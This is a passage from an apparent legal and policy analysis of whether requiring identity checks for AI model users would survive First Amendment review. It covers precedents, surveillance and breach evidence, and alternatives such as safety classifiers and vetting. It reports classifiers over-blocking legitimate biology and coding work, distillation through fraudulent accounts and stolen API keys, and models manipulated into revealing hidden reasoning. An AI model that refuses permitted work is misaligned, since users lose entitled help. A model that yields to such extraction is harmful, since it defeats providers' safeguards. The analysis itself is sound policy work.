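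*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is closer to the general ID rule in one respect, because people had to identify themselves before they spoke. The Ohio village required anyone going door to door for a cause to register with the mayor's office and carry a permit, which was free and routinely issued. Jehovah's Witnesses sued, and the Court ruled for them 8–1. It objected that canvassers lost their anonymity, that some people had religious or political reasons for refusing to ask permission, and that nobody could spontaneously decide to talk to a neighbor about an issue. The Court did not choose a level of scrutiny, because the ordinance covered so much speech unrelated to fraud or crime.

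An AI user would identify herself to a company instead of a mayor, and she could still leave her name off any leaflet she wrote with the model's help. A court might conclude that she can remain anonymous to her readers, which is the anonymity McIntyre wanted.

*McIntyre* also helps the user by distinguishing Ohio's law from a federal duty to report campaign spending, which the Court had approved in 1976. A spending report shows how much someone spent and on what, while a signed leaflet reveals exactly what its author thinks about a controversial issue. An identity record resembles the spending report if the company stores nothing else. If the company links that record to a chat history, the combined record can reveal more than a signed leaflet does, because the history includes questions and discarded drafts that the user never meant to publish.

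### Exacting scrutiny

The Court's main modern case on compelled disclosure is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of major donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The state said the lists helped it police fraud and that it would keep them confidential. Two charities refused to hand over their lists and sued, and the Court ruled for them 6–3.

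It applied exacting scrutiny, which has three parts. The disclosure requirement must be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest. That interest must be strong enough to match the seriousness of the burden. The requirement must also be narrowly tailored, although it need not be the least restrictive means.

Those words are close to the test in *Paxton*, but the Court applied them much more strictly to California. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and the trial court found no concrete case in which having a donor list before an investigation had helped. Officials could get the same list with a subpoena or an audit letter once they suspected someone, but they had never considered relying on those methods. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that California had to "demonstrate its need for universal production in light of any less intrusive alternatives".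 In *Paxton*, by contrast, Texas won even though the Court assumed that filters might work better than age checks.

California's promise of confidentiality did not save the rule either. The Court said such promises reduce the burden of disclosure but do not remove it. It also had reason to doubt this promise, because the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential donor schedules on its website. An expert witness for one of the charities found that he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address.

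Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority no longer required challengers to show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals, as earlier cases had. She noted that some donors are happy to be named publicly. She also cited a 2010 case in which the Court refused to strike down a law that made the names on referendum petitions public, because signers of a typical petition faced little risk. A government could make the same argument about typical chatbot users, most of whom have no reason to fear reprisals for asking about recipes or spreadsheets.

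The Court returned to the subject in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. The lower courts dismissed First Choice's federal lawsuit because no court had yet forced First Choice to comply with the subpoena, according to *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, an account of the case by the law firm Jenner & Block. The justices unanimously reversed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that demands for donors' names chill association even when only officials would see them, Mother Jones reported in *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). The decision was about whether First Choice could sue, so it did not finally settle whether the subpoena was lawful.

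### Whether exacting scrutiny fits an identity check

Opponents of the general ID rule would argue that exacting scrutiny is the better test because it directly addresses the loss of anonymity. The Court developed it partly from a 1960 case in which Arkansas required public school teachers to list every organization they belonged to. The state had a legitimate interest in hiring competent teachers, but most of the memberships had no bearing on competence. Similarly, most AI users' names have no bearing on any crime. Under exacting scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it needs a record of every user's name before it suspects anyone of a crime.

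The government would reply that the donor cases protect association, and a person who opens a chatbot account has not joined anything. The *Paxton* majority reviewed an ID requirement without mentioning *Bonta*, which Justice Kagan cited in her dissent. Exacting scrutiny also has less support on the Court than the 6–3 vote in *Bonta* suggests, because only Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett said it governs all compelled disclosure of association. Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Alito and Gorsuch saw no need to choose.

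The government's most persuasive distinction is that California collected the donors' names itself, while under the general ID rule the company keeps users' names until officials make a lawful request. That resembles the targeted approach the Court told California it could have used. But a charity already knows its major donors, whereas an AI company would collect most of its users' verified names only because the law required it to.

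A court would probably begin with intermediate scrutiny for a content-neutral ID rule and use the donor cases to assess how serious the burden is. The choice of test may then matter less than how the court treats alternatives. In *Bonta*, a donor case, the Supreme Court quoted *McCullen*, the abortion buffer zone case, for the point that efficiency is not the First Amendment's main objective. A judge who follows *McCullen* would demand much the same showing under intermediate scrutiny as under the exacting scrutiny applied in *Bonta*.

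The argument for exacting scrutiny is stronger when officials ask for particular records. If a state demanded the names of everyone who had asked a model about forming a union at a particular hospital, it would be seeking something close to a membership list, and the cases on donor disclosure would apply almost directly.

Justice Thomas's position is hard to predict. In his *Paxton* opinion, he gave little weight to adults' privacy. Yet in *McIntyre* he argued that the founding generation understood freedom of the press to protect anonymous political writing, and in *Bonta* he wrote that the right to assemble appears to include a right to associate anonymously. He might give more weight to the privacy of someone who uses an AI model to write political pamphlets than to that of someone who visits a pornography site.

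### Names and cards that companies already have

AI companies already know the names of many of their users. A subscriber who pays by credit card has given up much of her anonymity, so an ID check may seem like a formality to her.

A general ID rule would be a larger change for most users, because most ChatGPT accounts are free and can be opened without a payment card. A card also proves less than a passport, since it shows no date of birth or document number and the company doesn't compare the cardholder with a photograph. Someone who wants to ask about an illness privately can now use a free account with a new email address, and the rule would remove that option.

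California made a similar argument for collecting charities' donor lists, which the charities already sent to the federal tax authorities. The Supreme Court rejected it, partly because each new government demand adds to the risk of deterring people. That reasoning should apply more strongly when users chose to give the earlier information to a private company. Still, a court could reasonably find that the rule burdens a paying subscriber less than an anonymous free user.

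### The precedent from banking

The best precedent for the government is *Shultz*, the 1974 decision that upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules. Banks had to record their customers' identities and keep copies of many checks. The American Civil Liberties Union, itself a bank customer, argued that these records would expose its members and donors.

The Court answered that banks merely kept the records, and that the government needed legal process to see them. It called the ACLU's First Amendment claim premature because officials had not tried to obtain any membership information. Under the general ID rule, a private company also keeps the record and the government has to ask for it.

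Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, voted with the six-justice majority but warned that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise substantial constitutional questions. A chat history can reveal the same things in the person's own words.

In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers had no Fourth Amendment right to keep the government from obtaining their bank's records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it declined to extend that reasoning to phone location history and required a warrant for a week or more of it, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. An AI user could argue that saved conversations deserve at least as much protection. If courts agreed, that would limit the government's access to the conversations, but probably not to the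 identity record alone.

The ruling in *Shultz* that the ACLU sued too early would not necessarily defeat an AI user's claim. She would be challenging the requirement to identify herself before asking a question, which affects her immediately. In Jenner & Block's account of the First Choice case, the injury likewise came from the demand itself. But New Jersey had issued a subpoena, so the case does not overrule *Shultz* on records that officials have never requested. Probably the most important difference from *Shultz* is that asking a model a question is speech, whereas writing a check is mainly a way to pay.

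### How people respond to being watched

In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures made US internet surveillance widely known. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, and the earlier upward trend reversed. Reading these articles was legal, and Wikipedia did not ask readers for their names.

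Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used the same event in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014. They had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity and then compared Google search volumes before and after the disclosures. In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Searches for terms that were merely embarrassing fell less. If AI users react similarly, the nurse would be more likely to drop her question about the agency than her question about epilepsy.

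Both studies rely on one event, and other news could explain part of the change. Neither tested an ID check or a chatbot. A user who shows a passport might be more cautious than someone who has read about surveillance in the news, or she might forget about the check after a week.

More recently, David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states that had adopted age-check laws for pornography sites with searches in a weighted combination of other states. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, had fallen by 51 percent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48 percent. Pornhub had blocked visitors from most of these states, so the figures do not show how many adults refused to prove their age.

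Louisiana is a better test because Pornhub did introduce ID checks there. Its owner, Aylo, said traffic from the state dropped about 80 percent. Aylo was campaigning against these laws, and the lost visitors include minors and people who moved to other sites. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that many adults will not show ID for something they would rather keep private. Fewer people would probably leave a chatbot they use for work, although some might stop asking it personal questions.

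### Leaks of identity records

In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court relied on verification companies' incentive to protect users' privacy. Three months later, an attacker broke into a customer service contractor for Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users. Discord said in October 2025 that the attacker might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users had sent in the photos to appeal decisions about their age. They needed only to prove that they were old enough, but because someone kept the photos, they also lost control of their names and document numbers.

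In July 2025, hackers took about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app on which women warned each other about men they had dated. The women had submitted the images to verify their accounts, and Tea said it had stored them to comply with law enforcement requirements related to cyberbullying. Researchers then found that a second database exposed more than a million private messages, some about abortions and infidelity. An AI company that stored users' verified identities and conversations would hold the same two kinds of data.

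From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the verification law the following year.

These incidents do not show that every verification company will lose its records. Discord's breach affected a tiny share of its users, and Anthropic says the data Persona holds is encrypted in transit and in storage. But Discord's breach happened even though it, too, had strong incentives to prevent one.

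### People without the documents

Some adults could not comply. In *Who Lacks ID in America Today?* (2024), University of Maryland researchers used a 2023 survey to estimate that nearly 21 million adult citizens, just under 9 percent, had no current driver's license, and that about 2.6 million had no government photo ID of any kind. Two of the researchers had earlier estimated from 2020 survey data that more than 7 million had no unexpired government photo ID. That figure is probably the most relevant, because OpenAI's current check rejects expired documents. None of these estimates includes noncitizens.

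The Texas law gave people without an ID another option, since a site could accept transactional data instead. The general ID rule has no such option, so it effectively bans them until they get an ID. The *Paxton* majority stressed that Texas had not banned adults from anything.

The government could point to *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board* (2008), in which the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's photo ID requirement for voters. The lead opinion noted that the state offered free ID cards and concluded that, for most people, a trip to the motor vehicle office was not a substantial burden. Indiana also let voters without ID cast a provisional ballot and prove their eligibility within ten days. A legislature could give AI users a free card and a similar grace period, but they would still have to identify themselves eventually.

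## Whom an identity check stops and whom it burdens

A court would weigh those burdens against what the check achieves. Under intermediate scrutiny, both the effectiveness condition and the limit on excess burden depend on how well the check separates people who cause the harm from people who don't. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) analyzes age checks by comparing the government's goals with the properties of each verification method, and suggests that the approach could extend to other online rules. An identity check on AI users starts at a disadvantage because it establishes who a user is, which is only loosely connected to the harm.

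### Identity as a proxy for intent

Texas wants to keep children away from pornography, and an age check shows whether a visitor is a child, so it stops a 15-year-old and admits a 40-year-old. If every covered site ran a perfect check, no child would get into any of them.

A perfect identity check would still admit most people who plan to misuse an AI model. A man who intends to break into a hospital's network probably has a genuine passport. The provider can learn little about his plans from his name, which is useful only if it leads to something else, such as a record of earlier misuse, an entry on a list, or an address where the police can find him.

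The September 11 hijackers opened US bank accounts in their own names, using passports and other identification. According to the 9/11 Commission, no bank reported any of their transactions as suspicious before the attacks. Knowing these customers' identities did not help the banks prevent the attacks, but the account records later helped investigators reconstruct how al-Qaeda had paid for the plot.

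### How a check could reduce misuse

An identity check on AI users could still help in several ways:

- It could deter people who would misuse a model only if they felt anonymous.
- It could stop a banned user from simply opening another account.
- It could let the provider compare users' names with lists of people it may not serve.
- It could help investigators trace someone who has already committed a crime.
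- It could make it harder for one organization to open thousands of accounts.

How well an identity check deters misuse depends on who is considering it. A student in Ohio who wants to try writing malware will probably think again if the company has a copy of his driver's license. A criminal group in a country that does not extradite to the United States has less to fear from being identified.

Some banned users come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that the company had disrupted before. An identity record would force such a group to find a new person for each new account. But the general ID rule does not require companies to share the names of people they ban, so someone banned by OpenAI could show the same passport to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat actors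 may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

The general ID rule does not require screening against lists either. A legislature could add that requirement, but screening would catch only people whom the authorities already suspect and who use their own names.

The ability to trace users is probably the government's best argument for identity checks, since a verified name can save investigators several steps. Companies can sometimes trace users without one. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek from the technical data attached to their requests, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to known hacking groups. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.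 But these are successes, and companies have less to report about users they could not trace. An identity record would help most in those cases, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

### Who gets through

People with clean records pass any identity check, whatever they intend. So do insiders, such as a security company employee who decides to misuse their legitimate account.

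Others use someone else's identity, either stolen or borrowed from a willing friend. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of age-checking methods, points out that no method prevents an adult from setting up an account and letting a child use it. The weakness is greatest when a service checks only once and stores the result. An AI provider that inspects a passport at sign-up has the same problem, because it learns who opened the account but not who is using it.

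State-backed groups are the hardest to stop with an identity check, because a government can give its agents genuine documents. They are also a noticeable part of the known threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic suspected some of the groups behind them of working for governments. Others were state propaganda bodies, spyware vendors, profit-seeking criminals, or people with political motives. Employees of spyware vendors could presumably pass an identity check with their own documents.

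Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show each group's share of all misuse. An identity check might work better against ordinary misusers, who are less organized and rarely appear in such reports.

### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

The providers' own evidence for identity checks is strongest when the purpose is to limit mass account creation. Most of that evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but US companies object when competitors distill their models secretly and against their terms of service.

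In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the labs used commercial proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

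The campaigns then grew. By September Anthropic had identified seven, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). In one, operators affiliated with Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges between May and July. Also in September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described how operators had manipulated the company's models into revealing reasoning that it hides from users.

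An identity check would probably make this more expensive. A proxy service that now invents 20,000 customers would need documents for 20,000 different people, at least if the provider allowed only one account per person. But The Hacker News also reported that the services use stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. The legitimate customers those keys belong to would already have passed the check. A reseller could also pass it honestly and then serve thousands of people whom the provider never checks.

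A single distillation request may look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A verified name on each account might help the company connect those accounts, but would not make any one request look different.

Anthropic responded with stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which the proxy services had exploited most often, but it did not announce a check for everyone. Federal advice focuses on measures other than identity checks. A joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommends that AI companies take three immediate actions: detect suspicious activity, subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and share information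 with one another. A challenger to a mandatory identity check would quote that list in court.

Distillation is also a weak justification for the general ID rule, because the offenders are a handful of foreign companies and part of the harm is commercial. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the number of banned accounts that had already passed an ID check, which would be a far more useful figure.

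### What banks have learned

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, but there is less evidence than one would expect about how much this achieves.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) reviews 33 studies of the technology banks use against money laundering. It describes false positives as a key problem in monitoring transactions, since human analysts have to examine the alerts and decide which matter. It also cites research that found traditional blacklist-checking software not effective enough.

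The review covers compliance tools and does not measure how much crime the rules prevent. The policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules reduce criminals' finances by less than 0.1 percent. His figure depends on rough guesses about how much money criminals make and cannot include crimes that people never attempted because a bank would have asked for their names.

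Firms also don't always follow the rules. In a field experiment published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all.

Even if KYC worked well in banking, that success would transfer only partly to the general ID rule. A bank can compare a customer's stated business with the money that moves through the account, and it must report suspicious activity. The general ID rule leaves out this monitoring, the part of KYC that might reveal what a customer is doing.

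### Behavior after age-verification laws

State age-check laws provide better data on how people react to an online barrier. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 US internet users to compare states where Pornhub had restricted access with states where it had not, or had not yet.

Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied with the age-verification laws. Another 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else. People moved 10 from complying sites to noncomplying ones, and only the remaining 10 disappeared.

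The study's panel contains only adults and misses private browsing. Because Pornhub had closed in most of these states, the results mostly measure how people respond to a closed site. The evidence on minors is indirect and mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 used VPNs more than somewhat older adults did, which suggests that teenagers might too, but viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in households without them.

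Search data show a similar pattern. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the Google study described earlier, found that searches for VPNs rose by 23.6 percent in the three months after the laws took effect. The Phoenix Center (2025), a think tank, argued that the laws may impede adults' speech more than they curb minors' access, because minors are especially good at using VPNs. That is possible, but nobody can confirm it without browsing data on minors.

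VPNs would probably be less useful for evading a federal AI rule than a state age-verification law. A Texan can use a VPN to reach a site that checks only Texans, but a VPN wouldn't help with a provider that checked every user in the world. Users could still switch providers, and perhaps more of them would, because many AI models can do the same ordinary work.

For *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invited 1,635 adults to view clips from R-rated films, but first sent them to a realistic, fake age-verification service that assigned each person a method at random. Of those asked to tick a box saying they were adults, 99 percent did so. The completion rate was 86 percent for an email-based check and 51 percent for a facial age estimate.

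Only 23 percent completed a government-ID check. The figure was 24 percent when the service promised to use the data for nothing else and 27 percent when it promised to delete the data afterwards, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the service also tested whether a live person was in front of the camera, 18 percent finished.

Film clips are easy to give up, and the participants had never heard of the verification company. Someone who uses a frontier model for work would be much more likely to comply than they were. Goldman cautions in *More Data on Online Age Authentication Balk Rates* that the refusal rate varies with the site, the method and the people. Still, a legislature that expected nearly everyone to show ID would need evidence.

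### Lawful users lost for each target stopped

The figures in the table are all made up, to show how the same check can fit one problem well and another badly. Suppose every check stops 60 percent of the people it is aimed at, and 5 percent of lawful users give up rather than comply.

| | Age gate | General ID rule | High-risk tier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 visitors | 50,000,000 users | 20,000 applicants |
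| Targets among them | 100,000 minors | 500 serious misusers | 50 serious misusers |
| Targets stopped | 60,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Lawful users lost | 45,000 | About 2.5 million | About 1,000 |
| Lawful users lost per target stopped | 0.75 | About 8,300 | About 33 |

The checks are equally accurate, so the whole difference comes from how rare the targets are. The number of lawful users lost per target stopped is

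(0.05 × lawful users) ÷ (0.60 × targets),

which equals the number of lawful users per target divided by 12. The age gate has nine adults for every child, and 9 ÷ 12 is 0.75. The general ID rule has almost 100,000 lawful users for every serious misuser. The tier rule has 399, because people who have no use for relaxed safeguards never apply.

Even if better enforcement let the general ID rule stop all 500 misusers, the rule would still lose about 5,000 lawful users for each misuser stopped. To match the age gate's ratio while stopping 300 misusers, it could lose only 225 people out of nearly 50 million.

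The assumptions also favor identity checks. An age gate stops children by detecting them, while an identity check relies on deterrence, bans and the fear of arrest. If it stopped only 10 percent of misusers, the ratio would rise to about 50,000. And if three-quarters of lawful users refused, roughly as in the film-clip experiment, the figures would be about 11 for the age gate, 125,000 for the general ID rule and 500 for the tier rule.

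The ratio leaves out lawful users who comply. Under the general ID rule there would be about 47.5 million of them, and each would give up some anonymity. The ratio also weights all losses equally, although people who refuse the check lose the model altogether under the general ID rule but can keep using it with the ordinary safeguards under the tier rule.

### When the harm is severe enough

The government would object that these ratios compare unlike things. A teenager who watches a pornographic video and an attacker who shuts down a hospital each count as one target, although the attacker may do far more damage.

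Suppose each lawful user who gives up loses $200 a year in value, another invented figure. The general ID rule would then cost those users about $500 million a year. If the average misuser would have caused $10 million in damage, stopping 300 of them would prevent $3 billion, and the rule would look worthwhile even though about 8,300 lawful users give up for each misuser stopped. If the average were $1 million, the rule would prevent $300 million in damage and cost more than it saved. Even a small reduction in the probability of a biological attack that could kill thousands of people might outweigh a great deal of inconvenience.

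But an average can mislead, because the people a check stops may not be the most dangerous. Suppose the 300 people it stops are amateurs who would each have caused $100,000 in damage, and the 200 who get through are professionals who each cause $20 million. The check would then stop 60 percent of the misusers but prevent less than 1 percent of the damage.

For biology, amateurs may be the bigger worry, because a state weapons program has its own scientists, while a lone attacker may lack the expertise that a model can supply. This favors a check on access to the dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing misuse, which includes limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted uses, as one layer of defense among several. Vetting a use also means examining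 what the person wants the model for, which is better evidence of intent than a name.

Courts do not decide First Amendment cases by comparing dollar amounts, and no court has set a maximum ratio. Severe harm strengthens the government's interest and would probably make judges more willing to accept an imperfect rule, but *Ward*, the concert noise case, would still limit burdens that do not advance the government's goal.

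Under that standard, the number of innocent people checked matters less than what each check accomplishes. A pornography site needs to know whether a visitor is a child, and an age check can establish that she is not. If an AI company checks the identity of the nurse who asked about her blackouts, it learns her name, but that does not help it determine whether she is dangerous. Opponents would say that nearly all the burden falls on people like her and achieves nothing.

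The government could compare identity checks to license plates. Every car has a plate because nobody knows in advance which driver will flee an accident, and a record of all users might likewise be necessary to trace the few who commit crimes. This is a good argument if tracing depends on the record. But a license plate does not connect a driver's name to her private questions, and when California defended its universal collection of donor lists, the Court wanted evidence that investigators had needed them.

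### Open-weight models

Some people turned away by an identity check would not need a provider, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine without an account or an ID check. The largest models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it.

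The value of an identity rule therefore depends partly on how far these models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. At the end of 2026, the best of these models, mostly Chinese, were still some months behind. In tests after the June 2026 directive, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the disputed output of Fable 5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of many of its models.

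Distillation helps keep the gap small. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if their developers release them openly. An ID rule that hindered distillation might therefore slow the spread of the capabilities it was meant to control, though it could not recall models people had already downloaded.

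The gap also varies by task. The June tests covered routine defensive work, but Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Someone who needs that level of ability cannot get it from a downloadable model, at least for now. Even a few months' delay could help if software companies used the time to find and fix the flaws first.

A rule limited to frontier models would also leave older closed models uncovered. In the misuse cases Anthropic reported in September, offenders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, a distillation campaign, involved a Fable or Mythos model. Much of the documented misuse evidently did not require the newest model. The rule might still have covered some of the cases, because Opus was probably among the most capable public models for part of that period.

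Opponents would call the rule underinclusive. The government would rely on *Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court allowed Texas to address part of a problem. It could also explain the gap, since Congress can regulate a company in San Francisco but has little control over files that a company in Beijing has put on the internet. It could add that the Texas law had gaps too. In Brown and colleagues' data, about half of the viewing time was already on sites that ignored such laws.

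That comparison gives the government only limited help. The gap left by noncompliant pornography sites comes partly from weak enforcement and could shrink, because a state can sue those sites, as Florida has done. The gap left by open-weight models is more likely to grow as people copy the files. The rule might even make matters worse by pushing users from services that monitor for misuse to models that nobody monitors. If the government could not show that the rule made serious misuse harder, the rule might fail the effectiveness condition, which is usually easy to meet.

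A gap can also suggest that the government has another motive. If a legislature required ID from everyone who used a closed model to ask about politics or medicine, but ignored freely available models that could write the same malware, a judge might suspect that it wanted the records more than it wanted to prevent attacks. Exemptions would deepen that suspicion. For instance, a rule might excuse large business customers even though proxy services are known to steal API keys from their accounts.

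The high-risk tier rule is less vulnerable to this objection if it covers only abilities that open-weight models lack. A biologist could not then complain that the government demands her passport for help that anyone can get from a downloadable model. But the rule would need regular revision, because open-weight models may have by December an ability that only one company's model had in June.

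## Less restrictive alternatives to identifying every user

Asking for ID only before giving the most dangerous kinds of help is one of several ways to reduce misuse without identifying everyone. AI companies already use most of the others. Opponents of the general ID rule would offer all of them to a court as less restrictive alternatives, so it matters how well each one works and how much it burdens lawful users.

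### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

A safety classifier can work without the user's name because it assesses the request rather than the person. The best published evidence concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system built at Anthropic. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the protected model's internal signals during every conversation. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a separate AI model that examines the question and answer together. The system refuses only if the combined score is high enough.

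Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the system and found one serious weakness. Nobody found a method that got all eight test questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier version. These are Anthropic's own results, and they do not cover cyberattacks. Expert testers had also beaten an intermediate version, though it took them substantial effort.

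A classifier that wrongly blocks few questions on average can still block many from specialists. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the earlier version wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26 percent of those in a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, described asking Fable 5 to translate a genetics program he maintains into another programming language. The safeguards immediately rejected the request and offered him a weaker model.

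In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Everyday health questions benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer interventions per coding session than before, partly because the newer model is now allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them.

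Classifiers do little to stop misuse in which each request looks ordinary, such as distillation. They also do not give investigators the user's name if a dangerous answer gets through.

### Monitoring accounts and banning users

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a single request often does not reveal its purpose. A provider can learn more by watching an account over time. When an account sends many risky-looking cyber or biology requests, OpenAI may temporarily run extra automated checks on everything the account sends to certain models, including requests on other subjects. The company says a warning notice does not by itself mean the user broke its rules.

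Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can give each of their users a distinct code, which does not have to reveal who the user is. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can then suspend one user instead of the whole organization, after human review and warnings, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI admits that the system occasionally flags legitimate security work, and it lets users appeal.

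Bans work less well against people who open new accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company has a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

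### Identification after a warning sign

A law could leave most users anonymous and require ID only from those whose accounts raise serious warnings. The provider's staff would review the warnings, and the user would then have to show ID or lose access. Anthropic's check on flagged accounts already works roughly like this. Google DeepMind's safety plan (Shah and colleagues) also suggests restricting users who often trigger its monitors.

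Suppose one in every thousand of the 50 million users in the earlier hypothetical received a demand for ID. Only 50,000 people would have to choose between staying anonymous and keeping their accounts. If monitoring caught all 500 serious misusers, the demands would reach 99 lawful users for each misuser, compared with almost 100,000 if every user had to show ID.

Monitoring would not catch every dangerous user. Someone who gets what he needs in a single conversation may leave before he is asked for ID, and someone whose requests look ordinary may never be asked. The people wrongly asked would mostly be security researchers and biologists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many flagged users show ID, or how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

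### Vetting for high-risk work

A provider can also ask for ID before it relaxes its safeguards, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity. Anthropic has a similar program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, which it developed with the US government. OpenAI does not expect its requirements to prevent all misuse, and its *Request Daybreak Access* describes them as working with its other safeguards. Neither company has shown how much misuse its vetting prevents.

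Vetting can turn away the people it is meant to help. A security researcher complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that they had passed the ID check but were still refused, although they had already got into Anthropic's program without trouble. This is one unverified account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's policy of not overriding results by hand. This kind of vetting also does nothing about fraud, harassment or propaganda, since people can attempt those without relaxed safeguards.

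For biology, a provider may learn more by vetting the laboratory than by vetting the person. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic has exempted some users from its weapons classifiers after examining their organization's legitimacy and information security, which a driver's license does not show. This approach does not require every scientist to identify themselves to the AI company, although Anthropic requires a photo ID from whoever completes a business verification.

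This approach disadvantages independent researchers and students, who have no institution to vouch for them, and it relies on institutions to supervise their own staff. Anthropic is extending that responsibility with a system in which business customers store their own data and, by default, do any human review themselves.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials as well as instructions. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying.

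US companies screened synthetic DNA orders voluntarily until the government issued a screening policy on November 5, 2026. Wang (王, 2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (China Science Daily) that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

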